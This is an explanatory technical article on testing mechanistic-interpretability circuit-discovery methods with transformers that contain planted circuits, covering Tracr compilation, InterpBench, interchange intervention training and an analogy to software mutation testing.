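# Testing circuit-discovery methods on transformers with planted mechanisms

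## What do seeded faults and circuits have to do with each other?

Circuit discovery is the search for the part of a neural network that performs a given task. The networks are mostly transformers, the design behind today's language models. The part that performs the task is called a circuit, and it is a subgraph of the network's components and the connections between them. Researchers first found circuits by hand, but since 2023 they have also written a growing number of programs to find them. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) gathers thirteen such methods into one software library. Choosing between them requires a way to score the circuits they find, but nobody knows the correct circuit for an ordinary network trained only on its task.

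Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. A test suite is a collection of inputs to a program, each with its expected output, and a good suite detects the program's faults. But as Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) point out in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, the full set of faults in a program is usually unknowable, so this definition doesn't help people write tests or compare testing tools. Engineers instead put faults in on purpose and counted how many the suite caught. Circuit-discovery methods can be tested in a similar way, by building a network with a known circuit inside it and measuring how much of the circuit a method finds. Software engineers have had nearly fifty years to learn when such counts mislead, which is a reason to compare the two approaches.

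### Seeding faults in a program

The best-studied form of fault seeding is mutation testing. A tool applies a fixed rule to a program, such as "swap one comparison operator for another" or "delete a statement", to produce a copy with one small artificial fault, called a mutant. The tool then runs the test suite on the original and on every mutant. If any test gives a different result on a mutant than on the original, the suite has detected, or "killed", that mutant. In *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, Jia and Harman trace the idea to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971.

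A function min(a, b), which returns the smaller of two numbers, is enough to show the procedure. A set of course notes, *Lecture 2*, uses this version:

```
if (a < b)
    return a;
return b;
```

Suppose the suite has one test, which checks that min(2, 1) returns 1. One mutant changes a < b to a > b. It returns 2, so the test detects it. Another mutant deletes the first two lines and leaves only "return b". It returns 1, which is correct, so the test misses it. A second test, min(1, 2), would expose the fault. The last mutant changes a < b to a <= b. It takes a different path from the original only when a equals b, and then both paths return the same value. Its output matches the original's on every input, which makes it an equivalent mutant.

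| Version | min(2, 1) | min(1, 2) | min(5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| a > b | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| return b only | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| a <= b | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The mutation score is the share of mutants that a suite detects. Jia and Harman count only non-equivalent mutants, since it makes little sense to penalize a suite for missing a fault that has no effect. By this definition, the one-test suite scores one out of two, and adding min(1, 2) raises the score to two out of two. A tester who doesn't notice the equivalent mutant will record one out of three and then two out of three, and may look for another test to detect it, although no such test can exist.

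The equivalence is easy to spot in three lines of code, but no algorithm can detect it in general, because whether two arbitrary programs behave identically is undecidable. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) connects this to test generation. If an automatic method could always produce tests that separate a program from every alternative that behaves differently, then running the program and any alternative on those tests would show whether the two are equivalent. So the method cannot exist for most interesting classes of programs, and somebody has to inspect the surviving mutants.

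A high mutation score matters only if tests that catch planted faults also tend to catch faults that nobody planted. That inference rests on two assumptions. The first, the competent-programmer hypothesis, is that people write programs that are nearly right. In Budd and colleagues' version, either the program or one close to it computes the intended function. If so, real faults should look much like mutants, which are small textual slips.

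The coupling effect concerns larger faults. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, observed that tests that uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones. Just and colleagues define a complex fault as coupled to a set of simple faults if a test that detects all the simple ones also detects the complex one.

The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) treats a complex change to a program as several small changes, so a test that exposes one of them should expose the whole, unless the others mask its effect. Masking seems to be rare, at least in small programs. Jia and Harman describe experiments in which Jeff Offutt built tests to detect all mutants with one fault and found that the same tests detected over 99% of mutants with two or three. This is good evidence for coupling among artificial faults, but it doesn't show whether programmers'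 real mistakes behave the same way.

### A transformer as a graph

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it maintains a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position separately. Both read from the stream by taking its current contents as input, and write to it by adding their output to those contents. Because the outputs add up, a head in the first layer can feed any component in any later layer, not just the next one.

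So a graph is a natural way to draw the network. A node is a component such as an attention head or an MLP layer, and an edge is a path by which one node's output reaches another. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used a graph of it with about 32,000 edges. The number of edges depends on how finely one divides the network. Some researchers split each head's input into several parts, or give every neuron or token position its own node.

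To learn whether a node matters for a task, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its activation (the numbers it outputs) and measure how much the network's answer changes. The common forms are zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros; mean ablation, which uses the node's average activation over many prompts; and resample ablation, also called an interchange intervention, which uses the node's activation on a different prompt. Researchers can also ablate an edge by sending the replacement to only one receiving node while the others still get the original. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, citing an argument that zeros and averages push a network too far from any state it could reach. The node does produce the resampled activation on another prompt, though its combination with the rest of the current prompt may still be unusual.

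The standard example of a circuit found by hand concerns indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small does this on 79.7% of such prompts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attributed this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. In outline, some heads detect that one name occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this to suppress the repeated name, and name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. A circuit in this sense can also include parts that push against the right answer, as the negative name movers do here.

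The usual test of such a proposal is faithfulness: keep the circuit, ablate everything outside it, and check whether the network still does the task. For IOI one can measure the logit difference, which is the gap between the network's scores for "Mary" and "John". A more general measure compares the whole output. If $p_M$ is the full network's probability distribution over next tokens and $p_C$ is the distribution when only circuit $C$ is left intact, then

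$$F(C) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_C(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

where the average runs over prompts $x$ and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The best possible score is therefore zero. Search methods use the same quantity. ACDC, the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, starts from the full graph, works backwards from the output, and deletes each edge whose removal raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold.

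Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by faithfulness, completeness (it leaves out nothing relevant) and minimality (it contains nothing irrelevant). They concluded that the three criteria support their explanation but also point to gaps in it.

### Why a faithful circuit may be the wrong one

Faithfulness alone is too easy to satisfy. The entire network is trivially faithful and complete, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes, so faithfulness is a useful test only if the circuit must also be small. There are also different ways to ablate everything outside the circuit, and Seth and colleagues warn that switching from one to another can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

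A more basic problem is that several small circuits may be faithful at once. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must answer D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. They did three runs for each combination of five open Pythia models and five token conditions, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits had different edges, but edges found in only one condition also helped in the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance.

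When Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, the same tests detected the difference. This suggests that the tests were not simply too insensitive to find a difference elsewhere. I therefore take their result fairly literally, as showing that a search can return one of many interchangeable subgraphs, and that the faithfulness of the one it returns is weak evidence that the network relies on those particular edges.

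The score also does not reliably pick the better of two circuits of equal size. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits that four discovery methods returned on four tasks in pretrained language models. They judged each circuit by how often it gave the same answer as the full network on fresh prompts. KL faithfulness under resample ablation ranked the circuit that matched less often above the other in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method.

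In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues made variants of known circuits by swapping components in and out, and the type of ablation made a large difference. On the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs of variants under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. Part of that increase is unsurprising, since the measure used to check the rankings also relied on resampling. That measure compared the variants' behaviour and not their mechanisms, so these figures show that faithfulness can misrank circuits even on behaviour, which is easier to assess than mechanism.

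An alternative is to compare a method's output with a circuit that people have already worked out. Conmy and colleagues did this for ACDC. On the Greater-Than task, the algorithm kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But a hand-found circuit is also a hypothesis, and Conmy and colleagues say such circuits probably include some superfluous edges and miss some important ones. The comparison counts it as an error when the algorithm finds an important edge that the researchers missed, and an edge that both missed doesn't show up at all. Shared omissions are a real worry because ACDC automates the same patching procedure that people had been carrying out by hand.

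Even the content of the reference is a little uncertain. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the IOI circuit, whereas Geng and colleagues count 963. A score against such a reference has some value, but it measures agreement with earlier researchers rather than correctness.

### Planting the answer

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain in *InterpBench* that validating any procedure for checking circuits requires testing whether it separates true circuits from false ones. Nobody knows which circuits are true in the models of interest, so they use networks whose circuit is known because it was planted. Builders can compile a program directly into a transformer's weights, as the tool Tracr does, or train a network towards a circuit chosen beforehand. InterpBench contains 86 small transformers made the second way. On such networks, researchers can measure a method's recall (the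 share of the planted circuit that it returns) and its false-discovery rate (the share of what it returns that is not in the planted circuit).

Testing a discovery method on a planted circuit closely resembles mutation testing. The discovery method corresponds to the test suite, the planted circuit to the seeded fault, and recall to the mutation score. No publication seems to have drawn this comparison explicitly; Gupta and colleagues relate their benchmark to other interpretability benchmarks but not to software testing. The analogy therefore needs examining, and it is imperfect in at least two ways. A test only detects or misses a mutant, but a discovery method can also return parts of the network outside the planted circuit, so a second number is needed alongside recall. A mutant is also still almost entirely the program that its programmers wrote, while a network with a planted circuit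 may be entirely artificial.

The two assumptions behind mutation testing also have counterparts in circuit discovery, neither of which is obviously true. One would be that ordinary training produces circuits similar to the ones people plant. The other would be that a method able to recover planted circuits can also recover learned ones that are larger or messier.

*Fault-Based Testing* uses fish to illustrate the danger of generalizing from seeded faults to real ones. Wardens tag 1,000 chub and release them into a lake. Anglers later catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, so the lake holds about 6,000 untagged chub. Using the tagged chub to estimate the number of trout would work only if trout were just as easy to catch, or if one knew how much harder they were to catch. Seeded faults and planted circuits are like the chub, while real faults and learned circuits are like the trout.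 Developers eventually find and fix many real faults and leave a record of them, but there is no such record for learned circuits. Software researchers can therefore check whether the tests that caught the seeded faults would have caught those real faults too.

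## How is a program compiled into a transformer?

The most direct way to plant a circuit is to write an algorithm as a program and calculate weights that carry it out, with no training. This requires a programming language limited to what a transformer can do and a compiler that turns programs in that language into weights. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), and *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler for it.

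### The language

Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry per input token. Two variables are built in. `tokens` is the input itself, and `indices` numbers the positions from 0. The programmer builds every other variable from these.

Elementwise operations work on each position separately, so they correspond to MLP layers. For example, the test `tokens == "x"` gives 1, 0, 1, 0 on the input x a x c. Weiss and colleagues place no real restriction on what an elementwise operation may compute, because a large enough MLP can approximate almost any function of the numbers at one position.

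Only select and aggregate can move information between positions. Select applies a yes-or-no test to every pair of positions and returns the results as a table. For each position, aggregate then averages a variable over the positions selected for it. An attention head performs both operations. Select corresponds to the head's attention pattern, the weight each position gives to every other, and aggregate corresponds to the weighted average the head computes with that pattern.

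Three lines are enough to compute, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Weiss and colleagues wrote frac_prevs as a helper function for checking balanced brackets, and Lindner and colleagues made it their main example. On x a x c, the second line selects each position itself and everything before it. With one row for each position that receives information, the table is

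$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The third line averages the indicator 1, 0, 1, 0 over the selected entries in each row. The averages are 1/1, 1/2, 2/3 and 2/4, so the output is 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

RASP has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. One can therefore work out from a program how many layers and heads are enough for its task. Weiss and colleagues tested this by training transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, such as reversing and sorting. The best network for each task reached over 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and 96% on the eighth. They did not calculate weights from the programs, which they described as beyond the scope of their work.

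### From program to weights

Tracr starts by tracing the program into a graph. For frac_prevs, `tokens` leads to `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` both lead to `frac_prevs`. The user fixes a vocabulary and a maximum input length, so each variable has finitely many possible values, which the compiler works out.

Each variable then gets its own part of the residual stream, which no other variable uses anywhere in the network. A categorical variable has one direction for each possible value, with a 1 in the direction of the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable has a single direction, and its value is the magnitude along that direction. `is_x` has to be numerical because the program averages it. The compiled `frac_prevs` network has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, including the token, its position and a constant 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

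Next, the compiler translates each operation into a component. Elementwise operations on categorical variables become MLPs that work as lookup tables. For a numerical function, the first layer of the MLP sorts the input into narrow ranges and the second supplies an output for each range. For the indicator `is_x`, one hidden unit that reads the direction for "x" and writes to the direction for `is_x` would be enough.

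A select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head. A head forms a query at each receiving position and a key at each source position, and compares them to get a score. It turns the scores into weights and uses these to average the values from the source positions. If $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the contents of the residual stream at the two positions, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

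$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i^\top W_{QK}\,k_j)}{\sum_{j'}\exp(q_i^\top W_{QK}\,k_{j'})}.$$

Positions are categorical, so Tracr can write the table for `prevs` into the matrix $W_{QK}$. The product $q_i^\top W_{QK}k_j$ then looks up the entry for positions $i$ and $j$. By default, Tracr multiplies the entries by 100, so positions that `prevs` doesn't select get almost no attention weight.

Weights from this formula must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when the program selects nothing. Tracr therefore requires every input to start with a beginning-of-sequence token and gives it a score of 50, halfway between the scores of selected and unselected tokens. For the second x in `x a x c`, the tokens x, a and x each score 100, c scores 0, and the beginning token scores 50. The three selected tokens get a weight of almost exactly 1/3 each, while the beginning token gets less than $10^{-22}$.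 The head averages their values, 1, 0 and 1, to get 2/3, and a second matrix writes the result to the `frac_prevs` direction.

The compiler must also place each component in a layer after everything it depends on. Attention and MLP layers alternate in Tracr's transformers, always starting with attention. The indicator goes into the first MLP layer and the averaging head into the second attention layer, so the first attention layer and the second MLP layer are unused. Tracr places components using heuristics, which can produce a network with more layers than the program needs.

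| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | x | c |
| After attention 1 (idle) | – | – | – | – |
| MLP 1 writes `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention 2 writes `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| After MLP 2 (idle) | no change | no change | no change | no change |

Finally, Tracr merges components that share a layer and assembles the weight matrices. According to DeepMind's documentation, none of these steps uses gradient descent, the usual method of training a network.

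Tracr does not accept every RASP program. For example, RASP lets a programmer join two selectors with "or", but attention heads can't do this in general. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 to a token that satisfies both conditions and 1 to a token that satisfies only one. After multiplication by 100, the tokens with 2 get nearly all the weight. Lindner and colleagues prove that, except for very special selectors, no attention matrix solves this problem. A programmer can avoid it by first building a variable that holds pairs of values. Lindner and colleagues chose not to automate this workaround, partly because it would break the one-to-one match between selectors in the program and heads in the network.

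### The edges of the true circuit

That match makes it possible to read the true circuit off the program. With separate inputs for a head's queries, keys and values, the circuit for frac_prevs has five edges:

| Edge | What it carries |
|---|---|
| token embedding → MLP 1 | which token is at each position |
| MLP 1 → attention 2, value input | `is_x` |
| position embedding → attention 2, query input | the receiving position |
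| position embedding → attention 2, key input | the source position |
| attention 2 → output | `frac_prevs` |

The head's weights also connect it to the beginning token and the constant 1. Those connections don't affect the answer here, because every position selects at least itself.

The number of edges depends on how one draws the graph. Conmy and colleagues give ten for this program and fifteen for one that reverses a list. *Reverse official*, a documentation page for a later circuit-discovery library, shows their list-reversing circuit with only ten.

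The type of ablation matters more, because it changes which connections belong in the circuit. Position embeddings are the same for every prompt, so replacing one with its value on another prompt has no effect. The two position edges in the table are therefore necessary under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, which leaves three edges. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* makes this argument about Tracr networks, and for the list-reversing program the circuit shrinks from ten edges to two. Conmy and colleagues avoided the problem by randomizing the position embeddings in the prompts that supplied the replacement activations. So even in a compiled network, the correct circuit depends on the ablation, and a recall figure is meaningful only alongside the ablation used to define that circuit.

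In addition to a list of edges, the compiler records which direction holds each variable, so a compiled network can also test methods that look for variables rather than connections. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) uses these labels to describe one known computation in different coordinates. A detector for "A followed by B" only has to read one coordinate if that coordinate represents the pair, but it needs the product of two if "previous token is A" and "current token is B" are held separately.

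### Where the programs come from

A benchmark needs many programs, but RASP is awkward to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 programs for *TracrBench*, writing 72 by hand and using GPT-4 to write the other 49. They accepted a program only if it ran without errors, matched an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs, passed Tracr's validator, and compiled into a transformer that also gave the right outputs. Most of the programs have 3 to 10 RASP functions, but the longest has 43, and the largest compiled network has 2.7 million parameters.

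They then used 20 programs as examples in the prompt and tested several models on the other 101. GPT-4-turbo, with five attempts at each, wrote 57 correctly. It succeeded on 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the difficulty was mostly with RASP, which is rare in training data. The models were from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better.

Gupta and colleagues used 59 TracrBench programs in InterpBench and added 26 that GPT-4 wrote. A program does not always yield a usable network. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained more natural-looking networks to implement 30 TracrBench candidates and kept only the eight that passed their check.

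To train a decompiler, other researchers have generated many programs by randomly recombining basic operations. Thurnherr and Scheurer object that these programs are often hard to decipher and don't resemble realistic algorithms. Their objection matters less for training a decompiler than for judging whether a method finds mechanisms that people would recognize.

### Compilers after Tracr

*ALTA* (2024) introduces another language and compiler, in which a program consists of variables, attention heads and rules for the MLP. It supports loops, which Tracr does not, and focuses on transformers that use the same weights in every layer. But it has little support for numerical computation and can't represent a probability distribution over outputs. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modifies the ALTA compiler to use fewer weights, partly by storing a yes-or-no variable in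 one direction instead of two.

A second line of work puts algorithms into existing language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) distils algorithms into pretrained models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on Qwenputer, which compiles a computer into the weights of a pretrained language model. This approach is attractive for testing circuit discovery because a planted mechanism could sit among learned ones, like a mutation in an otherwise normal program.

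Since late 2026, language models have also written weights without a compiler. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) produces transformers this way, with no special programming language in between. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models received a game's description and source code and wrote networks to play it. Judging by the accompanying design notes, the models first planned what each hidden unit should compute, then set the weights accordingly.

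Having a language model design the networks could provide many more with known mechanisms, but the account of each mechanism is less reliable. Tracr derives the weights from the program by fixed rules, whereas someone has to check a language model's design notes against the weights. The networks also share some of Tracr's oddities. In one, only 815 of 20,486 weights were non-zero, and the network used only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer.

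### What is unnatural about a compiled network

Gupta and colleagues list the main differences between Tracr's output and an ordinary trained transformer. Most of the weights and activations are zero, and the network uses only a small part of its activations for the task. As a result, some components do nothing, including layers in frac_prevs. The network also has no superposition, which is when a network stores more features than it has dimensions by having them share directions.

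Some other differences come from the RASP language itself. RASP programs output definite values, while language models output probabilities, and many learned circuits work by making some tokens a little more or less likely. Tracr's transformers also leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step that most transformers include. A compiled transformer may even use a different algorithm from the one a trained transformer would learn. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers to sort, the transformers succeeded with one layer fewer than the RASP program required. They seemed to have learned to count how often each token occurred, which works when there are few distinct tokens.

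Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that because Tracr's compiled networks are simple, a method that works on them may fail on trained networks, but a method that works on trained networks should also work on them. They conclude that Tracr is suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues also treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement, but they allow that some methods might rely on properties that only trained networks have. For example, in the list-reversing program, each position attends almost entirely to one other, so a small change in the attention scores barely changes the attention weights. A discovery method that estimates importance from gradients could overlook those scores, even if it works well on the softer attention of a trained network. A failure on Tracr therefore may not mean that a method would fail on trained networks.

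One of these oddities is that each feature in a compiled network lines up with a single coordinate of the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the coordinates would hide this. But rotation wouldn't change what any head or MLP contributes to the output, so it wouldn't affect a method that searches for circuits among whole components.

### Why compression is not enough

Lindner and colleagues also tried to make the networks more natural by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They used one matrix $W$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, where $D$ is the original number of dimensions and $d$ is the smaller number. Components multiply by $W$ when they write to the stream and by its transpose $W^\top$ when they read from it. Training adjusts only $W$ and leaves every other weight as Tracr set it. It minimizes

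$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x),\hat f_W(x)\big)+\sum_i\big\|h_i(x)-\hat h_{W,i}(x)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $f$ and $\hat f_W$ are the outputs of the original and compressed networks, and $h_i$ and $\hat h_{W,i}$ are their outputs at layer $i$. The first term rewards the right answer and the second rewards reaching it in the same way.

For `frac_prevs`, compression reduced 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance. With 8 dimensions, the directions for `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the token "x" stayed mostly separate. The network dropped the directions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need. Compression also produced superposition, because the network stored the positions in overlapping directions.

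However, compression does not produce a natural network. Gupta and colleagues object that the structure stays the same and that components whose weights are all zero remain. If a component outputs zero for every input, multiplying its output by $W$ still gives zero, so the two idle layers in frac_prevs stay idle at any level of compression.

Compression can also make the ground-truth circuit inaccurate by introducing connections that the program doesn't contain. A component that reads the compressed stream receives $hWW^\top$ instead of the original contents $h$. Unless $WW^\top$ is the identity matrix, a component that should read one variable may also pick up traces of others.

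Lindner and colleagues found a larger change when they compressed a compiled sorting program. The program finds each token's place in the sorted list by counting the tokens no larger than it, and a second attention layer then moves the token there. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The compiled network represents each target position with its own direction, whereas the compressed one seems to store the position as a single number. After compression, the compiler's labels no longer described the network exactly, even though training had penalized differences from the original at every layer.

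Training more of the weights could make the network more like a normally trained one, but it would also make it easier for the network to stop implementing the program. Gupta and colleagues therefore use the compiled network only as a reference, and train a new transformer with a loss that penalizes departures from the planted circuit.

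## How can a network be trained to contain a known circuit?

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench by extending interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). People often have a good idea of how to break a task into steps, and IIT trains a network to follow those steps internally. Geiger and colleagues hoped this would make networks generalize better and be easier to interpret, and they tried it on handwritten digits, navigation commands and logical relations between sentences. IIT is useful for benchmarks because the builders decide before training which component will compute each step.

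### Comparing two models under the same intervention

Interchange intervention training (IIT) uses two models. The high-level model is a small, fully understood computation, such as a program or a network compiled with Tracr. The low-level model is the network being trained. Before training, researchers choose a map $\Pi$ that assigns each variable in the high-level model to one or more components of the low-level model.

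Ordinary training compares a network's answer with the correct answer. IIT compares how the two models respond to the same interchange intervention. Each training step uses two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$, and one high-level variable $V^H$. Both models first process the source, and the training program records the value of $V^H$ and the activations of the matching components $\Pi(V^H)$. Both models then process the base, but with the recorded values in place of the ones they would have computed. The loss measures how far apart the two outputs are:

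$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}}=\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(M^H,b,s,V^H),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M^L,b,s,\Pi(V^H))\Big).$$

Here $M^H$ is the high-level model, $M^L$ is the low-level network, and $\mathrm{IntInv}(M,b,s,V)$ is the output of $M$ on the base $b$ when $V$ is set to the value it takes on the source $s$. Training changes only the weights of $M^L$. Since the output depends on activations from both runs, the gradients adjust how the network processes both the source and the base.

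Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden units,

$$h_1=0.45x_1+0.05x_2,\qquad h_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2,$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1+h_2$ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is right on every input. The high-level model stores $x_1$ in a variable $V_1$ and $x_2$ in $V_2$, and the map assigns these to $h_1$ and $h_2$.

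Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and the intervention is on $V_1$. In the high-level model, $V_1$ becomes 1 and $V_2$ is still 1, so the answer is "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.45 and $h_2$ is still 0.5. They add up to only 0.95, so the answer is "false". The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs, but only because each hidden unit also depends slightly on the other input.

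There are 32 possible interventions, one for each combination of the 16 ordered input pairs and the two variables. The models' outputs match on 26 of them, or 81.25%, a share that Geiger and colleagues call the interchange intervention accuracy. One training update raised the weight from $x_1$ to $h_1$ to about 0.50 and the weight from $x_2$ to $h_2$ to about 0.55, with small changes to the output weights. After that update, the outputs matched on all 32.

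If the IIT loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the high-level model correctly predicts the effect of every interchange intervention on the components in the map. Geiger and colleagues prove this and call the high-level model a causal abstraction of the network. For larger networks there are too many pairs to test, so researchers estimate the accuracy of the model's predictions from a random sample.

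### The components outside the map

The guarantee covers only components that the map includes. A transformer usually has others, and IIT never intervenes on them. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this problem using a network that should compute $3x+2$ by adding the outputs of three nodes. The map includes only one node, which outputs $3x+2$. The other two, A and B, output $x$ and $-x$, which cancel out.

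The table shows what happens when the base is $x=1$ and the source is $x=4$. The last column gives the answer the network should produce if the mapped node alone performs the computation assigned to it.

| Resampled node | Mapped node | A | B | Output | Should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| mapped node | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| A | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | −4 | 2 | 5 |
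| A and B | 5 | 4 | −4 | 5 | 5 |

The network is perfectly accurate and responds correctly to every intervention on the mapped node, so its IIT loss is zero. Yet resampling A alone changes the answer from 5 to 8, which would make the network a poor benchmark. A discovery method that resampled A would detect this effect and might well include A in the circuit. The benchmark would then count including A as an error, although the method had measured A's effect correctly.

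On their project web page, Gupta and colleagues trace the problem to the definition of abstraction. Geiger and colleagues say that IIT guarantees a "constructive abstraction", a term from earlier work on causality by Beckers and Halpern. But that definition also covers interventions on components outside the map, which the IIT loss doesn't test. The proof therefore holds for interventions on mapped components, but it doesn't show that the rest of the network is irrelevant.

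### The strictness loss

Strict interchange intervention training, or SIIT, adds a loss for exactly these components. The training program picks a component $V^L$ outside the map, resamples it, and penalizes the network if the output is no longer the correct answer $y_b$ for the base:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}}=\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M^L,b,s,V^L)\big).$$

In the $3x+2$ network, resampling A gives 8 instead of 5, a squared error of 9. For base input $b$ and source input $s$, the squared error is $(s-b)^2$. To remove this error, training has to make A's output constant across inputs, and the same goes for B.

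The full objective also includes a behaviour loss, which is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers when nobody intervenes:

$$\mathcal{L}=w_{\text{beh}}\sum_b\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,M^L(b)\big)+w_{\text{IIT}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}}+w_{\text{strict}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}}.$$

Gupta and colleagues tried other ways to keep computation inside the circuit, including freezing the weights outside it and blocking gradients to them. Neither worked as well. They suggest this may be because their networks were small and started from random weights. A component with frozen random weights keeps adding noise to the residual stream, and a small stream has little room to keep that noise separate from the signal. The strictness loss greatly reduced the size of the outputs from some components outside the circuit.

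A component outside the planted circuit can still satisfy the strictness loss if it adds a constant. Suppose the mapped node outputs $3x$ and another node always outputs 2. Resampling the other node replaces 2 with 2, so the loss is zero even though the 2 in $3x + 2$ comes from outside the circuit. Zero ablation would reveal this effect but resampling would not, as with the position embeddings in Tracr networks. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the circuit had substantial effects under zero ablation. The loss also applies only to inputs like those in training, so a component that is constant on them may vary on others.

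Gupta and colleagues first trained with the three losses in turn, updating the weights after each one. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, worried that this meant searching for a minimum of three different functions instead of one. Adding the losses together had worked worse, but they found that it worked well after they lowered a setting in the Adam optimizer from its usual 0.999 to 0.9. Adam scales its steps using a running average of squared gradients, and the lower setting shortens the span of that average from roughly 1,000 steps to about ten.

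Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed which components the strictness loss resamples. The original version resampled one at a time, so the others were always intact. They speculated that a network could exploit this through backup behaviour, in which some components compensate when another is disturbed. For example, two spare heads might do the same job, with a later MLP ignoring whichever one had been resampled. Their version resamples each spare component with a probability of 50%, independently of the others.

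Choosing the spare components independently matters because a loss that always resampled all of them at once would miss the fault. As the last row of the table shows, resampling A and B together from the same source leaves the answer unchanged. With independent choices, the intervention includes exactly one of A and B half the time.

### How Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench

For most of InterpBench, the high-level models are Tracr networks and the variables are their attention heads and MLPs. Gupta and colleagues gave each new network the same number of layers as its Tracr counterpart but more attention heads, so a discovery method has heads to reject. Tracr networks usually have one or two heads per layer, while the new ones have up to four. Each head in the new networks has half the internal dimension of a Tracr head, and the residual stream is only as wide as the heads in one layer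 combined.

The map pairs each compiled MLP with the MLP in the same layer of the new network, and each compiled head with a randomly chosen head in the same layer. The random choice prevents a method from doing well simply by favouring, say, the first head in each layer.

In the trained version of `frac_prevs`, for example, the circuit consists of the first layer's MLP and the second layer's third head. A two-layer network with four heads per layer has ten components, so eight would be outside this circuit.

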